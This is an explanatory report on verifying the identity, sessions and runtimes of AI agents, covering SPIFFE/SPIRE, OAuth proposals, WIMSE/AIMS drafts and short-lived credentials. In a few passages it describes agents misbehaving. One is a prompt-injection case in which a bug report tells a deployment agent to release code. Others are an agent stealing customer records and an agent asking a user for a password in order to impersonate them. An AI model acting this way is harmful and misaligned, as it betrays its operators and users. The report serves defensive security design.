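# Verifying the identity of AI agent sessions and the software that runs them

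## What a service can know about the software that sends it a request

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its output through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Much of an agent's work involves asking other computer systems to do things, such as open a file, pay an invoice or change a setting. The system that receives such a request over a network, called the receiving service, must either act on it or refuse. The request may include a name, but a sender can give any name, so the service needs further evidence of who runs the agent, which run of the agent sent the request and what software produced it.

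Most methods for identifying agents build on methods developed over decades to identify people and ordinary programs over a network. The older methods work less well for agents because, unlike a conventional program, an agent does not just follow its code. Its next action also depends on a model, written instructions and whatever text it has just read, and all of these can change while the agent's name and keys stay the same.

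### The parts of an agent

An agent's language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, with code that uses them to turn one text into another. The model cannot send requests itself, so an ordinary program sends them. That program also assembles the text for the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for and passes the result back. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that an agent may repeat this loop several times, fetching new data or tools for the model.

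The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Operators usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the program gives the model at every call, and they choose the tools. Many agents also keep a memory, ranging from a transcript of the current task to notes from months of earlier tasks. The program runs on a host, meaning a machine and its operating system, but the model often runs on the computers of another company that sells access to it.

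The runtime consists of the host machine, program, model, system prompt, tools and stored memory that together produce an agent's actions. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, with a start, an end and its own state. Two sessions of the same agent can run at the same time with identical software but different tasks.

Changing one line of the system prompt can change what an agent does, even if the model and the program stay the same. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) place most identity-related weaknesses in configurable parts such as the prompt. An attacker can insert instructions, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the model.

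### Digests, signatures, certificates, tokens and TLS

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file or text. The standard function SHA-256, for example, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different one. Comparing digests therefore shows whether a file has changed, but not who made it or whether it is safe to run.

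Digital signatures supply the missing link to a person or organisation. A signer uses a secret private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the mathematically related public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact text, but not that the text is true. The signature also stays valid if someone records it and sends it again, so a service that wants to identify a sender will often supply a new random number and require a signature over it. This fresh signature, called a proof of possession, shows that the sender holds the private key that belongs to its credential.

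A public key is only a number, so the receiving service still has to learn whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given name until a set date. The organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. A service that already trusts the authority's public key can check certificates for senders it has had no earlier contact with.

Certificates and tokens are both credentials, meaning data that lets a receiving service check a claim of identity. An issuer checks a program and then gives it a token, a small piece of data that typically states who the holder is, what the holder may do, at which service and until when. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The same is true of an API key, a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, states that static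 API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Two machines agree on fresh secret keys and encrypt everything that passes between them, so an eavesdropper cannot read the traffic or alter it unnoticed. On the ordinary web, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the certificate's private key (proof of possession). TLS protects the connection, but it does not show the server whether the client program has been tampered with.

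### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorization determines whether that sender may have what it asks for. A bank clerk who has checked a customer's passport has authenticated the customer but has not yet authorized a withdrawal.

In practice, services often use a single secret, such as an API key, to establish both who is sending a request and what the sender is allowed to do. The key commonly gives whoever sends it access to everything the service offers. This is convenient when the sender is a small script with one job, but it suits an agent poorly because the operator cannot list in advance everything the agent will try.

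### A deployment agent and six questions about it

A company might use an agent named `spiffe://example.org/agents/deploy` to release new versions of its own software. The name follows the format set by SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework that gives each workload, or running piece of software, its own identity. Here, `example.org` stands for the organisation responsible for the name, and `/agents/deploy` identifies the agent.

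This agent asks the production gateway to release new code. The gateway is the receiving service, and it controls what goes onto the computers that customers use. The company's records contain a session number for this run of the agent and two approved digests, one for the agent's image (the program packaged with the libraries it needs) and one for its system prompt. The agent's credential expires ten minutes after it is issued.

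To decide well, the gateway needs answers to six questions.

1. **Who vouches for the sender?** The credential has to come from an issuer that the gateway already trusts, here the company's own identity system.
2. **Does the sender hold the key?** A copied credential looks the same as the original, so the gateway needs a fresh signature too.
3. **Does the request belong to this session?** The agent may have many runs going at once, and somebody may have recorded a valid request an hour ago and sent it again.
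4. **Is the runtime an approved build?** The agent's name and key can be genuine while the software behind them is something nobody at the company has reviewed.
5. **Is it still that build?** Approval happens at one moment, and an administrator or an intruder may have edited the prompt or added a tool since.
6. **May it do this?** Permission to deploy code in general does not settle whether this release should go out now, to these machines.

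Answering one question does little to answer the next. For example, the ten-minute credential limits how long a thief can use a copy, but a tampered agent can get a new credential every ten minutes if the issuer never examines the software. Similarly, if the agent just wrote both approved digests into its request, the gateway would learn almost nothing, because any sender can copy 64 characters. The gateway needs evidence from something that measured the running software, and a reason to trust whatever did the measuring. The main way to get this evidence is remote attestation, in which one machine checks a signed record of what software another is running.

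Many organisations do not yet identify agents individually. Otsuka and colleagues repeat figures from an earlier industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. The figures are second-hand and their precision means little, but they fit the habits that NIST describes. When several agents share one key, the receiving service cannot tell which of them sent a request, so it cannot check that agent's session or software.

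### Unsigned and drifted runtimes

A runtime that fails the checks on its software is called unsigned if at least one required part lacks a valid signature from an approved signer. It is called drifted if it no longer matches what the company approved.

Software can drift from its approved version whether or not it is signed. If a company's build team signs a newer image of the deployment agent and an engineer installs it before anyone has approved it for production, the runtime has drifted even though all its signatures are valid. A developer's new prototype is unsigned but has not drifted, because no version of it was ever approved.

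An unsigned or drifted agent is not necessarily malicious. Most unsigned software is unfinished or informal, and drift often comes from an urgent repair or a reworded prompt. Conversely, a signed runtime that matches its approved version exactly may contain a serious flaw that the reviewers missed. The gateway may still have good reason to refuse an unsigned or drifted agent, because the company's review does not cover what is running. Refusing it for that reason does not mean the gateway has detected an attack.

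### Five troublesome senders

Each of the following senders could put the same request to the gateway under the deployment agent's name.

| Sender | What reaches the gateway | The question it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor with no credential | The agent's name, with nothing to support it | Who vouches for the sender? |
| A thief with a stolen credential | A genuine credential, copied from a log or a file | Does the sender hold the key? |
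| The genuine agent with an altered runtime | A genuine credential and a fresh signature | Is it still that build? |
| A host that sends false reports about its software | The approved digests, while other software runs | Is the runtime an approved build? |
| The genuine, unaltered agent, acting on hostile text | Valid evidence on every point of identity and software | May it do this? |

A gateway can easily reject an impostor who has stolen an agent's credential but not its private key, provided the gateway requires proof of possession. If it accepts bearer tokens, it will treat the thief as the agent. A thief who has also taken the private key will pass the proof-of-possession test. The gateway must then rely on the session, which may show that the key was used in a run the company never started, or on evidence about the machine that sent the request.

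An altered runtime is hard to notice from outside because the agent can keep the same name and key. Checks on the host can find the alteration if the host's reports are accurate. An intruder who controls the host can falsify those reports, so in that case the gateway needs measurements that the host's own software cannot forge. These are usually signed measurements from a separate chip or a protected part of the processor.

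The last sender, an agent affected by prompt injection, most separates agents from older software. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the model treats it as instructions. Suppose the deployment agent reads a bug report before each release, and an outsider has written in the report that the agent should deploy a particular version immediately. The agent's image and prompt match, the key is in the right place and the session is live, but the company would still want the gateway to refuse the resulting request.

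Better identity checks do not close this gap. Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload credentials show that a service is communicating with a trusted process, but do not guarantee what that process will do next. A conventional authorization check may also let the request through, because this agent has permission to release code. The gateway, or a system behind it, has to examine the particular release.

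### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Booth and colleagues note in a concept paper that organisations have used software to automate work and run cloud services for well over a decade. They expect agents to sharply increase the scale and range of this automation because agents make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published the paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April.

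The paper listed existing standards that might be suitable, including SPIFFE, but proposed no new one. It also raised unsettled questions about whether an agent's identity should last or end with its task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware or software. Other questions were what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an operator can grant the least privilege necessary when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. In April, Otsuka and colleagues judged the paper's direction sound but found no guidance in it that anyone could implement. That is accurate, though the paper's purpose was to collect views.

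*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for November, reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses and mentions a planned project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorization for agents. NIST's August post drew on these responses to describe how people were giving agents their own passwords and leaving long-lived keys in configuration files and logs. Some ran agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which lets the agent impersonate the user and makes it hard to establish afterwards whether the user or the agent acted. The post also cautions against relying on human approval as the remedy, since people who face too many prompts begin to click "allow" by reflex.

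According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026) added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* to the series of posts on agents. By mid-November, the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and moved to reviewing feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI".

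The initial effort is deliberately limited to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. One candidate use is automated software deployment, as in the example above. Agents from untrusted outside sources are left for possible later work. The concept paper groups its questions under identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. It has no heading for whether the running software matches an approved build, and addresses this only indirectly, through a question about tying identity to hardware or software and a short note on SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE that can check a workload's properties before issuing it an identity.

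## What exactly is being identified: the model, the program, the running copy or the session

The name `spiffe://example.org/agents/deploy` could refer to the model that chooses the agent's actions, the program and instructions that the company approved, one copy of that program on one machine, or one run of the agent on one task. The difference hardly matters for a script that runs once a night on a single server, but an agent platform may run thousands of copies of one agent at once, replace the model behind them and move a half-finished task to another machine. The production gateway must then be able to determine which of the four a credential covers.

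### Four candidates

A model remains the same model as long as its weights stay the same. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights share this identity even if they behave differently, so it cannot distinguish one agent from another. A model's identity is also hard to check. Many developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training data and intended use, but these provide no cryptographic guarantee that the model answering a request is the one described.

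The program here means the agent's image together with its system prompt and tools. Strictly, it stays the same only while every digest matches. People usually speak in a looser sense, in which the deployment agent is still the same agent after a new release because the company says so. The gateway cannot determine which build is running from a name used in this looser sense.

A running copy, which standards documents usually call an instance, is one process on one host. A session can outlast that process, because a platform can save the session's state and resume it in a new process. One process can also serve many sessions.

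| Candidate | What makes it the same one tomorrow | What can change in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights | Prompt, tools, host and task |
| Program | The same digests or, in the looser sense, the operator's decision to keep the name | Host, task and number of copies |
| Running copy | The same process, still running | The task and sometimes the model it calls |
| Session | An unbroken record of one task's state | Process and host, if the platform restores the state |

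Personal agents that people keep for months do not fit this table well. Their owners may change the model, the chat application and the server and still consider it the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines such an agent by its lasting identity, memory and code, and treats the model and the program around it as replaceable. Whether the changed agent is still the same one then depends partly on who has the authority to approve a successor, which a receiving service cannot find out by examining the software.

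### Why the methods used for people do not carry over

Login systems check people by something they are, such as a fingerprint, something they have, such as a phone, or something they know, such as a password. These checks work because a person has one body, a phone can be in only one place, and nobody can copy a password directly from another person's head. Software can be copied perfectly, and the copies can run in many places at once.

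The digest of an agent's files is the closest thing it has to a fingerprint, but it is the same for every copy. Behaviour is a poor substitute because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, still propose a "behavioural fingerprint" that compares an agent's performance over time with what its declared model should produce. This might reveal that someone has swapped the model, but it could not distinguish between two faithful copies, which ought to behave alike.

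Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, test the model more directly by checking for a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's text that anyone can detect with public information. An examiner sends the agent a new prompt and looks for the pattern in the reply. A pass shows that the watermarked model wrote that reply. However, an agent that normally runs on a different model could also pass by forwarding the prompt to the watermarked one.

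Secrets work no better, because every copy of a settings file contains the same password. A model that can read a password may also reveal it to an attacker who uses prompt injection. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, which only the surrounding program may use. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

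Most proposals for identifying agents rely on possession of a private key. An ordinary key file is as easy to copy as a password. A security chip can keep the key from leaving the machine, and Otsuka and colleagues consider some tie to hardware like this necessary to enforce that an agent is unique. But a signature from the chip shows only that some program on that machine could use the key. Someone still has to track which copies are running and which key each one uses.

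### Five hard cases

Suppose an engineer restores the deployment agent from a backup while the original is still running, and the backup includes the private key. The model and program are the same, but there are now two running copies and two sessions. Both copies pass the gateway's proof-of-possession test, and the gateway's log attributes everything they do to one agent.

The same confusion arises on a larger scale with OAuth, a widely used standard in which an authorization server issues tokens that grant limited access to a service. Each piece of software registered with the server gets a client identifier. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, notes that an agent platform registers once and then runs many agents under one client identifier, the only one the receiving service gets. McGuinness's essay *Client Instances Are Actors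 Not New Clients* gives the example of a planning agent that steals customer records while its token, permissions and proof of possession are all valid. The client identifier does not show which copy of the agent stole the records.

McGuinness would address this by having an attester, usually the platform's own control system, give every instance a unique identifier that lasts as long as the instance does. The instance also proves that it holds a key. But if the attester gives one identifier to a whole pool of copies, the original problem returns, and the authorization server cannot detect the mistake.

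If the deployment agent starts a subagent to run some tests, the subagent is a new running copy with its own session, and perhaps its own model and prompt. It should inherit only part of the first agent's authority. Under McGuinness's proposal, a subagent that needs its own token presents its own evidence, and the new token names both the subagent and the agent that started it. A compromised agent therefore cannot use subagents to conceal its involvement, at least while every authorization server along the way follows the same rules. The gateway needs both names and the narrower permissions, but if the subagent reuses its parent's token, the gateway can identify only the parent.

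When an operator upgrades a model but keeps its name, the model's identity changes, even though the instance and the session may continue. This matters to a service that accepted the agent because of tests on the old model. McGuinness lets the token include the agent's main model and requires fresh evidence after a change. But tokens already in use still list the old model until they expire, and the authorization server cannot detect whether a platform skips the update. The platform may also send individual operations to other models without changing the model listed in the token. A service that depends on the model's identity needs to check the model's version, when it was last confirmed, and whether the platform itself confirmed it.

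Restoring an agent's memory on another host ends one running copy and starts another. McGuinness would let the agent keep its instance identifier but expects it to use a new key. The agent must then obtain new tokens, because its refresh tokens (long-lived tokens used for renewal) work only with the old key. If someone restores the memory twice, both copies have the same past, so nobody can tell from their memories which is the successor. The platform has to decide, and the gateway needs that decision and information on whether the old copy has stopped.

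An agent that resumes a conversation smoothly may still have lost part of its setup. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which some resumed agents gave replies that seemed appropriate but identified themselves as the underlying model's default assistant instead of the persona their operator had given them. The paper concludes that an agent's behaviour depends partly on how system prompts and restored sessions are handled. The experiments compressed the timing of scheduled turns, so they do not show what happens over weeks of real use.

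Xu and colleagues propose a partial check in which the agent and the party checking it each compute a digest of their shared conversation, and the agent signs its result. A mismatch means one side has lost or altered some of the history. A match is weaker evidence, because any copy with the transcript and the key can produce it, whatever its system prompt. Their security proof treats a false digest as a forged signature, but their threat model allows an attacker to control the agent, and such an attacker could sign any digest with the agent's real key.

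In the last case, an engineer gives the agent her own login, so the service can identify only her account. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using OAuth instead. The engineer logs in herself and approves limited access, and the agent receives a token that identifies them both, so it never needs her password. The service needs both identities because it may allow the engineer to do things that it doesn't allow her agent to do.

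### Software or instance? The IETF discussion of November 2026

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in the OAuth client identifier, while McGuinness expects that identifier to name a platform with many agents. At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, a joint session of its OAuth and workload identity groups discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the community has not always clearly distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one instance of it. She uses the subagent as her example and asks what the service dealing with it needs to know.

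She answers that it depends on the purpose. Settling who is liable for a bad purchase requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. A service that wants to offer agents a more convenient interface may only need to know that the sender is an agent. More detailed identification can also reduce privacy, since lasting identifiers make it easier to link a person's activities across services. For the deployment agent, the gateway needs the software's identity to apply the company's approval and the instance's identity to stop one faulty copy without stopping the others.

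### Ways of naming an agent

The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has drafted a format for identifiers that an organisation assigns within its own domain. SPIFFE identifiers, such as the deployment agent's name, are one widely used kind. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier. That rule alone does not determine whether two running copies count as one agent or two.

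*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft, proposes an agent identifier that is meaningless to outsiders, such as `wimse://acme.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e`. The platform can change the agent's display name, but it can never change this identifier or give it to another agent. Receiving services must compare the identifier as a whole and may not base permissions on parts of it. This prevents a rule such as "anything under `/agents/` may deploy", which would let any agent deploy if its creator chose the right path.

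An agent could instead use a digest of its public key as its name. Nobody has to assign such a name, and anyone can check that the sender holds the matching private key. McGuinness rejects the idea because replacing the key would make the agent look like a new one and cut it off from its permissions and audit history. Operators replace keys routinely, often when they move an agent between machines. A digest also means nothing to an auditor.

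Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, largely avoid this problem. A DID such as `did:example:agent123` points to a public document, often stored on a blockchain, that lists the holder's current keys. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that an agent can replace its keys without involving a certificate authority. The document contains no identity attributes, so to learn who runs the agent, a service needs a verifiable credential, which is a statement about the agent signed by an issuer the service trusts.

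*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking an agent's decentralized identifier (DID) to its owner, its software version and a digest of its model. Ramil and colleagues object that the digest is only a label certified by an outside issuer and does not show which model is running.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) starts from what someone dealing with an AI system needs to find out about it. The paper proposes identifiers for instances of a system, such as one chat session with a model. Each identifier also leads to information about the system behind the instance, much as an aircraft's identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of its type. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest where an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts real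 people. The follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), leaves open what information an identifier should include, where to require one, and how to stop attackers from using identifiers to target particular agents.

| Name | Who creates it | Does it survive a change of key? | What the service has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMSE or SPIFFE identifier | The organisation responsible for the domain | Yes | That organisation's issuer |
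| Digest of a public key | Whoever makes the key | No | No issuer, but it learns only that the same key is in use |
| Decentralized identifier | Whoever controls the identifier | Yes, if its registry allows updates | The registry and the issuers of any credentials |
| ID for an AI system | The deployer, in the version that Chan and colleagues explore | Depends on how the deployer builds it | The deployer's information about its system |

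### Are agents just workloads?

Kasselman and colleagues began their draft as a personal submission, and the WIMSE group had adopted it by September 2026. The draft, which the group now calls AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), is still a work in progress. The July version describes how existing standards fit together, from identifiers and credentials to permissions and monitoring. It defines no new protocol but is meant to show where something is missing.

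AIMS starts from the premise that an agent is a workload. Like any workload, it needs an identifier, a credential tied to that identifier, and ways to authenticate and obtain permission. Existing standards, some finished and some still in draft, already cover each of these. On this view, the unusual features of agents make them riskier but do not change how they prove their identity.

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo says the field has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. He grants that agents choose their actions as they run, often work across several organisations, start and stop quickly, and make attractive targets. He also names missing pieces, such as a good way for an agent to get human approval mid-task. As evidence that the approach works, he cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which let workloads connect to their platforms without fixed API keys. This shows that the credentials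 work in practice, but not that they identify the model behind an agent. NIST took a similar view in its August post, describing many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades.

Supporters of a separate identity system argue that agents can be created on demand without being enrolled and can move between platforms, while existing systems assume central registration, lasting identifiers and a stable environment. Ramil and colleagues add that a central registrar makes little sense for software that people can copy and retire at machine speed across platforms that do not trust each other. Supporters also argue that trust in an agent depends on its model and current state, which ordinary workload credentials leave out. They conclude that agents need names they control themselves, along with checks on their model and state at the time of the request.

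That last premise is the best objection to AIMS. A SPIFFE credential can show which container is running, but not which weights produced the request. Kasselman and colleagues have a partial reply, since an issuer can examine software measurements, configuration and hardware evidence before it grants or renews a credential. But AIMS does not require any particular check, so two agents with equally valid credentials may have been checked very differently. A decentralized identifier does not solve this problem either, and Ramil and colleagues themselves describe SPIFFE as complementary to their framework.

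The best objection to a separate system is that someone still has to vouch for the agent. In AgentDID, by Xu and colleagues, a controller creates the agent's keys and registers its identifier. Issuers then check the agent's model and tools, and each party that deals with the agent keeps a list of issuers it trusts. The security proof assumes that the controller and issuers behave correctly. The agent therefore does not create and manage its identity alone, but the arrangement still has real advantages that supporters can cite. No single provider controls all of it, and an agent can keep its name when it changes platforms.

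AgentDID is also slow for routine use. On an Ethereum test network, registration took about 15 seconds, at an estimated cost of $0.88 at ordinary network prices. A full check took about 13.5 seconds. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds of that, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and most of the rest was a trial task for the agent. The total time stayed steady with up to 50 pairs of agents at once, but an agent that makes hundreds of short requests could not repeat the full check for each one.

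Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles. But they mainly compare agents with people, and AIMS does not treat agents as people. In their own survey, they rate WIMSE and SPIFFE as ready to use for identity but not for authorization. Ni and Liu (2026) take a middle position in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*. They want agents to have independent identities but would establish them within WIMSE.

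The case for existing standards is stronger for the deployment agent. The company already runs the agent, the issuer and the gateway, so a blockchain would add delay without giving the gateway any new information about the software. Carleton's draft extends the approach to outside platforms. An administrator approves a platform's issuer once, and the authorization server then accepts new agents from that platform without registering each one. This addresses much of the complaint about central registration, but only for agents whose platform the administrator already trusts. Someone who runs an agent at home without a platform has no issuer for the administrator to approve.

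## How a running agent gets a credential and proves that it holds the key

An agent that has just started has no credential, and an issuer should not give one to a process it cannot identify. If the operator puts a password on the machine beforehand, something has to protect that password. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes a typical chain. A vault holds the database password, a token unlocks the vault, the company's build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with its own password. Engineers call the last secret in such a chain "secret zero". It tends to stay the same for years because replacing it is risky, and anyone who can read the file it is in can use it.

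SPIFFE lets a new process get its first credential without already having a secret (a "secret zero"). The issuer identifies the process from facts that other systems report. The operating system reports which user account the process runs under, and a cloud provider reports which machine it runs on. The issuer has to trust these systems.

### How SPIRE issues a credential

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs credentials, and a helper program on every machine. SPIRE's name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how the two work together.

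Before the deployment agent can get a credential, an administrator has to register it with the server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a registration entry contains a SPIFFE ID, a parent ID and one or more selectors. The SPIFFE ID is the name the server will issue to the agent, here `spiffe://example.org/agents/deploy`. The parent ID determines which machines may run the agent. Selectors are properties that the process must have, such as a particular user account or image digest.

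When the helper starts, it must prove to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it can fetch a document describing the machine, signed by Amazon. The server checks the document and asks Amazon for further details, such as the network group the machine belongs to. On a company's own hardware, the helper can use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose private keys never leave it. The server encrypts a random value so that only that chip can decrypt it, and the helper sends back the decrypted value. If neither method is available, an administrator can give the helper a join token, a secret that works only once. This reintroduces a small secret zero, and the proof is only as trustworthy as the way the administrator delivers the token.

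The server then gives the helper a credential of its own and a list of the registration entries for that machine. For each entry, the helper creates a key pair and asks the server to sign a certificate for the public key, so the private key never travels over the network.

When the deployment agent starts, it contacts the helper through a local socket, a channel open only to programs on the same machine. It sends no password. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process that opened the connection, then looks up that process's properties. It may also query Kubernetes, a system for running containers (isolated running copies of images), to find which image the process came from. If the process has every property in the entry, the helper gives it the certificate, the private key, and the public keys for checking other workloads' credentials.

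According to *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020), credentials last one hour by default, but administrators can set a different lifetime for each identity. The deployment agent's credential lasts ten minutes. The helper creates a new key and gets a new certificate before the old one expires, so nobody has to remember to replace it.

Companies have used this method at scale for years. In *Solving the Bottom Turtle*, the SPIFFE project's book about its framework, engineers at Uber, Pinterest, ByteDance and Square describe moving their services to SPIFFE. ByteDance runs thousands of services. These accounts are favourable, appear in the project's own book and concern conventional programs, but an agent's program goes through the same steps.

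### What the issuer checks, and what it misses

The selectors in a registration entry determine how strict it is. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives an example with only two selectors, which require the process to run in the `default` section of a Kubernetes cluster and under the `default` account. Kubernetes uses both by default, so an unrelated program could receive the identity by accident. Vega gives a much stricter entry for a payments service, which must run on a machine in a particular network group, in the `payments` section, under its own account and from a particular image.

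The deployment agent's entry should likewise include the digest of its approved image. Without the digest, an engineer's prototype running under the right account would receive the agent's real credential. The company also has to control who can set the properties that the entry relies on. SPIFFE's book warns that any selector a workload can alter for itself is insecure.

An image digest leaves out much of the agent's runtime. If the program loads its system prompt from a separate file after it starts, the prompt can change while the image stays the same. The model may run on another company's computers, where the helper cannot examine it. Vega lists continuous verification of every workload's integrity among the project's goals, but SPIRE's standard checks look at a process's properties only when it asks for a credential, and they don't examine what the process has loaded into memory.

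Kasselman and colleagues use the term "posture assessment" for an issuer's wider checks on software, configuration and hardware. Depending on the result, the issuer can grant or refuse a credential, or change its name, attributes or lifetime. For example, the company could issue the normal ten-minute credential if the prompt's digest matches the approved one, and otherwise a credential that works only in the test environment. A short lifetime also lets the issuer repeat the checks every few minutes, although it can miss a change that someone makes and reverses between renewals.

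### When an intruder controls a machine

Unit 42 demonstrated that an intruder with full administrative control of a machine can obtain every identity registered there, though it had not seen attackers do this. SPIRE is designed to limit the damage to that machine, because the server gives each machine's helper only the identities that belong on that machine. But if the deployment agent's entry applies to 200 machines, an intruder can obtain its identity by breaking into any one of them.

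An intruder gains much more by taking over the SPIRE server, because it holds the signing key and can create any identity in the company's domain. SPIFFE's book strongly recommends running it on separate hardware from ordinary workloads. The database behind the server needs the same protection, because someone who can edit the registration entries can register another program as the deployment agent. SPIFFE's 2026 article describes these entries as ordinary files with "nothing to leak", so they don't need to be secret, but the company must still control who can change them.

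The helper must also verify that it has reached the real server. It usually does this with a file of trusted public keys that someone copied to the machine beforehand. An attacker who can add a key to this file could impersonate the server and then make the machine's workloads accept false credentials. The 2026 article proposes giving the servers TPMs too, so that helpers can use hardware evidence to verify them. It also rejects using a cloud provider's identity documents, since these make the provider the real root of trust. That argument is strong for a company with its own hardware, but a company that rents all its machines has to trust the provider anyway.

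A TPM used this way proves only which machine is making the request. According to the article, checking whether the machine's software is in good condition requires remote attestation.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Under AIMS, only the program surrounding the model may use the agent's credentials. When the model produces a request such as "release version 4.2 of the shop", the program builds the message, adds the credential and signs it.

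This rule is easy to break by accident. Many agents can run commands on their host, and the program passes the output back to the model. If the agent's account can read a settings file that contains an API key, one command can pass the key to the model. An error message that includes the full text of a failed request can do the same.

SPIRE does not by itself stop a command run by an agent from obtaining the agent's credential and printing the private key. A command run inside the agent's container starts a process that has many of the same properties as the agent's main program. Unless the registration entry distinguishes the two, that process can get the credential from SPIRE's helper. Operators can avoid this by running commands in a separate container that has no access to the helper's socket, or by adding a selector that only the main program matches, such as the location of the program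 file.

People can also give the model a secret directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent pause and ask its user for information. In its August 2026 post, NIST points out that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using it for sensitive information.

Some older services accept only a fixed key. The agent can use its short-lived credential to log in to a secrets manager, a program that stores such keys, and fetch the one it needs. To comply with AIMS, the agent's program must keep this key from the model as well. SPIFFE's book accepts this arrangement but notes that relying heavily on secrets managers keeps shared secrets in use.

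### Why static keys are a poor fit for agents

NIST acknowledges that a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get a first version of an agent working. It argues against using one partly because an operator usually cannot use such a key to let an agent read records but not delete them. A long-lived bearer token can at least include limits on what its holder may do. Agents increase the danger because they carry their keys across many networks and tools, and a key can leak at any of them.

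A static API key may also keep working for three months after an agent that existed for only ten minutes is gone. NIST recommends tokens that an issuer creates when the agent needs them, with narrow permissions and a named recipient. It notes that the standards for this already exist. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they are hard to replace. Every program that uses a key has to switch to the new one at about the same time.

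Static keys remain common, but the industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite counted organisations that run agents on shared API keys, so it doesn't show what proportion of agents or tool servers depend on them. Otsuka and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, where they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. Nobody can replace that many keys by hand every few minutes, so short-lived keys require automatic issuance of the kind SPIRE provides.

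### How long a stolen copy stays useful

Suppose a bearer credential has a lifetime of *L*, and a thief copies it at a random moment *t* after its issue. The copy works for the remaining time, *L* − *t*. If every moment is equally likely, the average is

(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2.

A stolen 90-day key therefore works for 45 days on average, almost 13,000 times as long as the 5-minute average for a stolen ten-minute token. With SPIRE's default lifetime of one hour, the average is 30 minutes.

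The calculation assumes that nobody notices the theft and cancels the credential. It also assumes that the thief is equally likely to copy the credential at any point in its life, which isn't true if it is renewed early. If the deployment agent replaces each ten-minute token after five minutes, the token in use always has between five and ten minutes left, or 7.5 on average. A key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it.

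Short lifetimes help even more when an attacker finds the credential later. Suppose an agent writes its credential to a log at a random point in the credential's life, and an attacker reads the log a week later. A 90-day key will still work about 92% of the time (83 cases out of 90), while a ten-minute token will always have expired.

Short-lived credentials help mainly after the company has removed an intruder from the machine, because the last credential the intruder copied expires within minutes. While still on the machine, the intruder can copy each new credential as it arrives, so the short lifetime helps much less.

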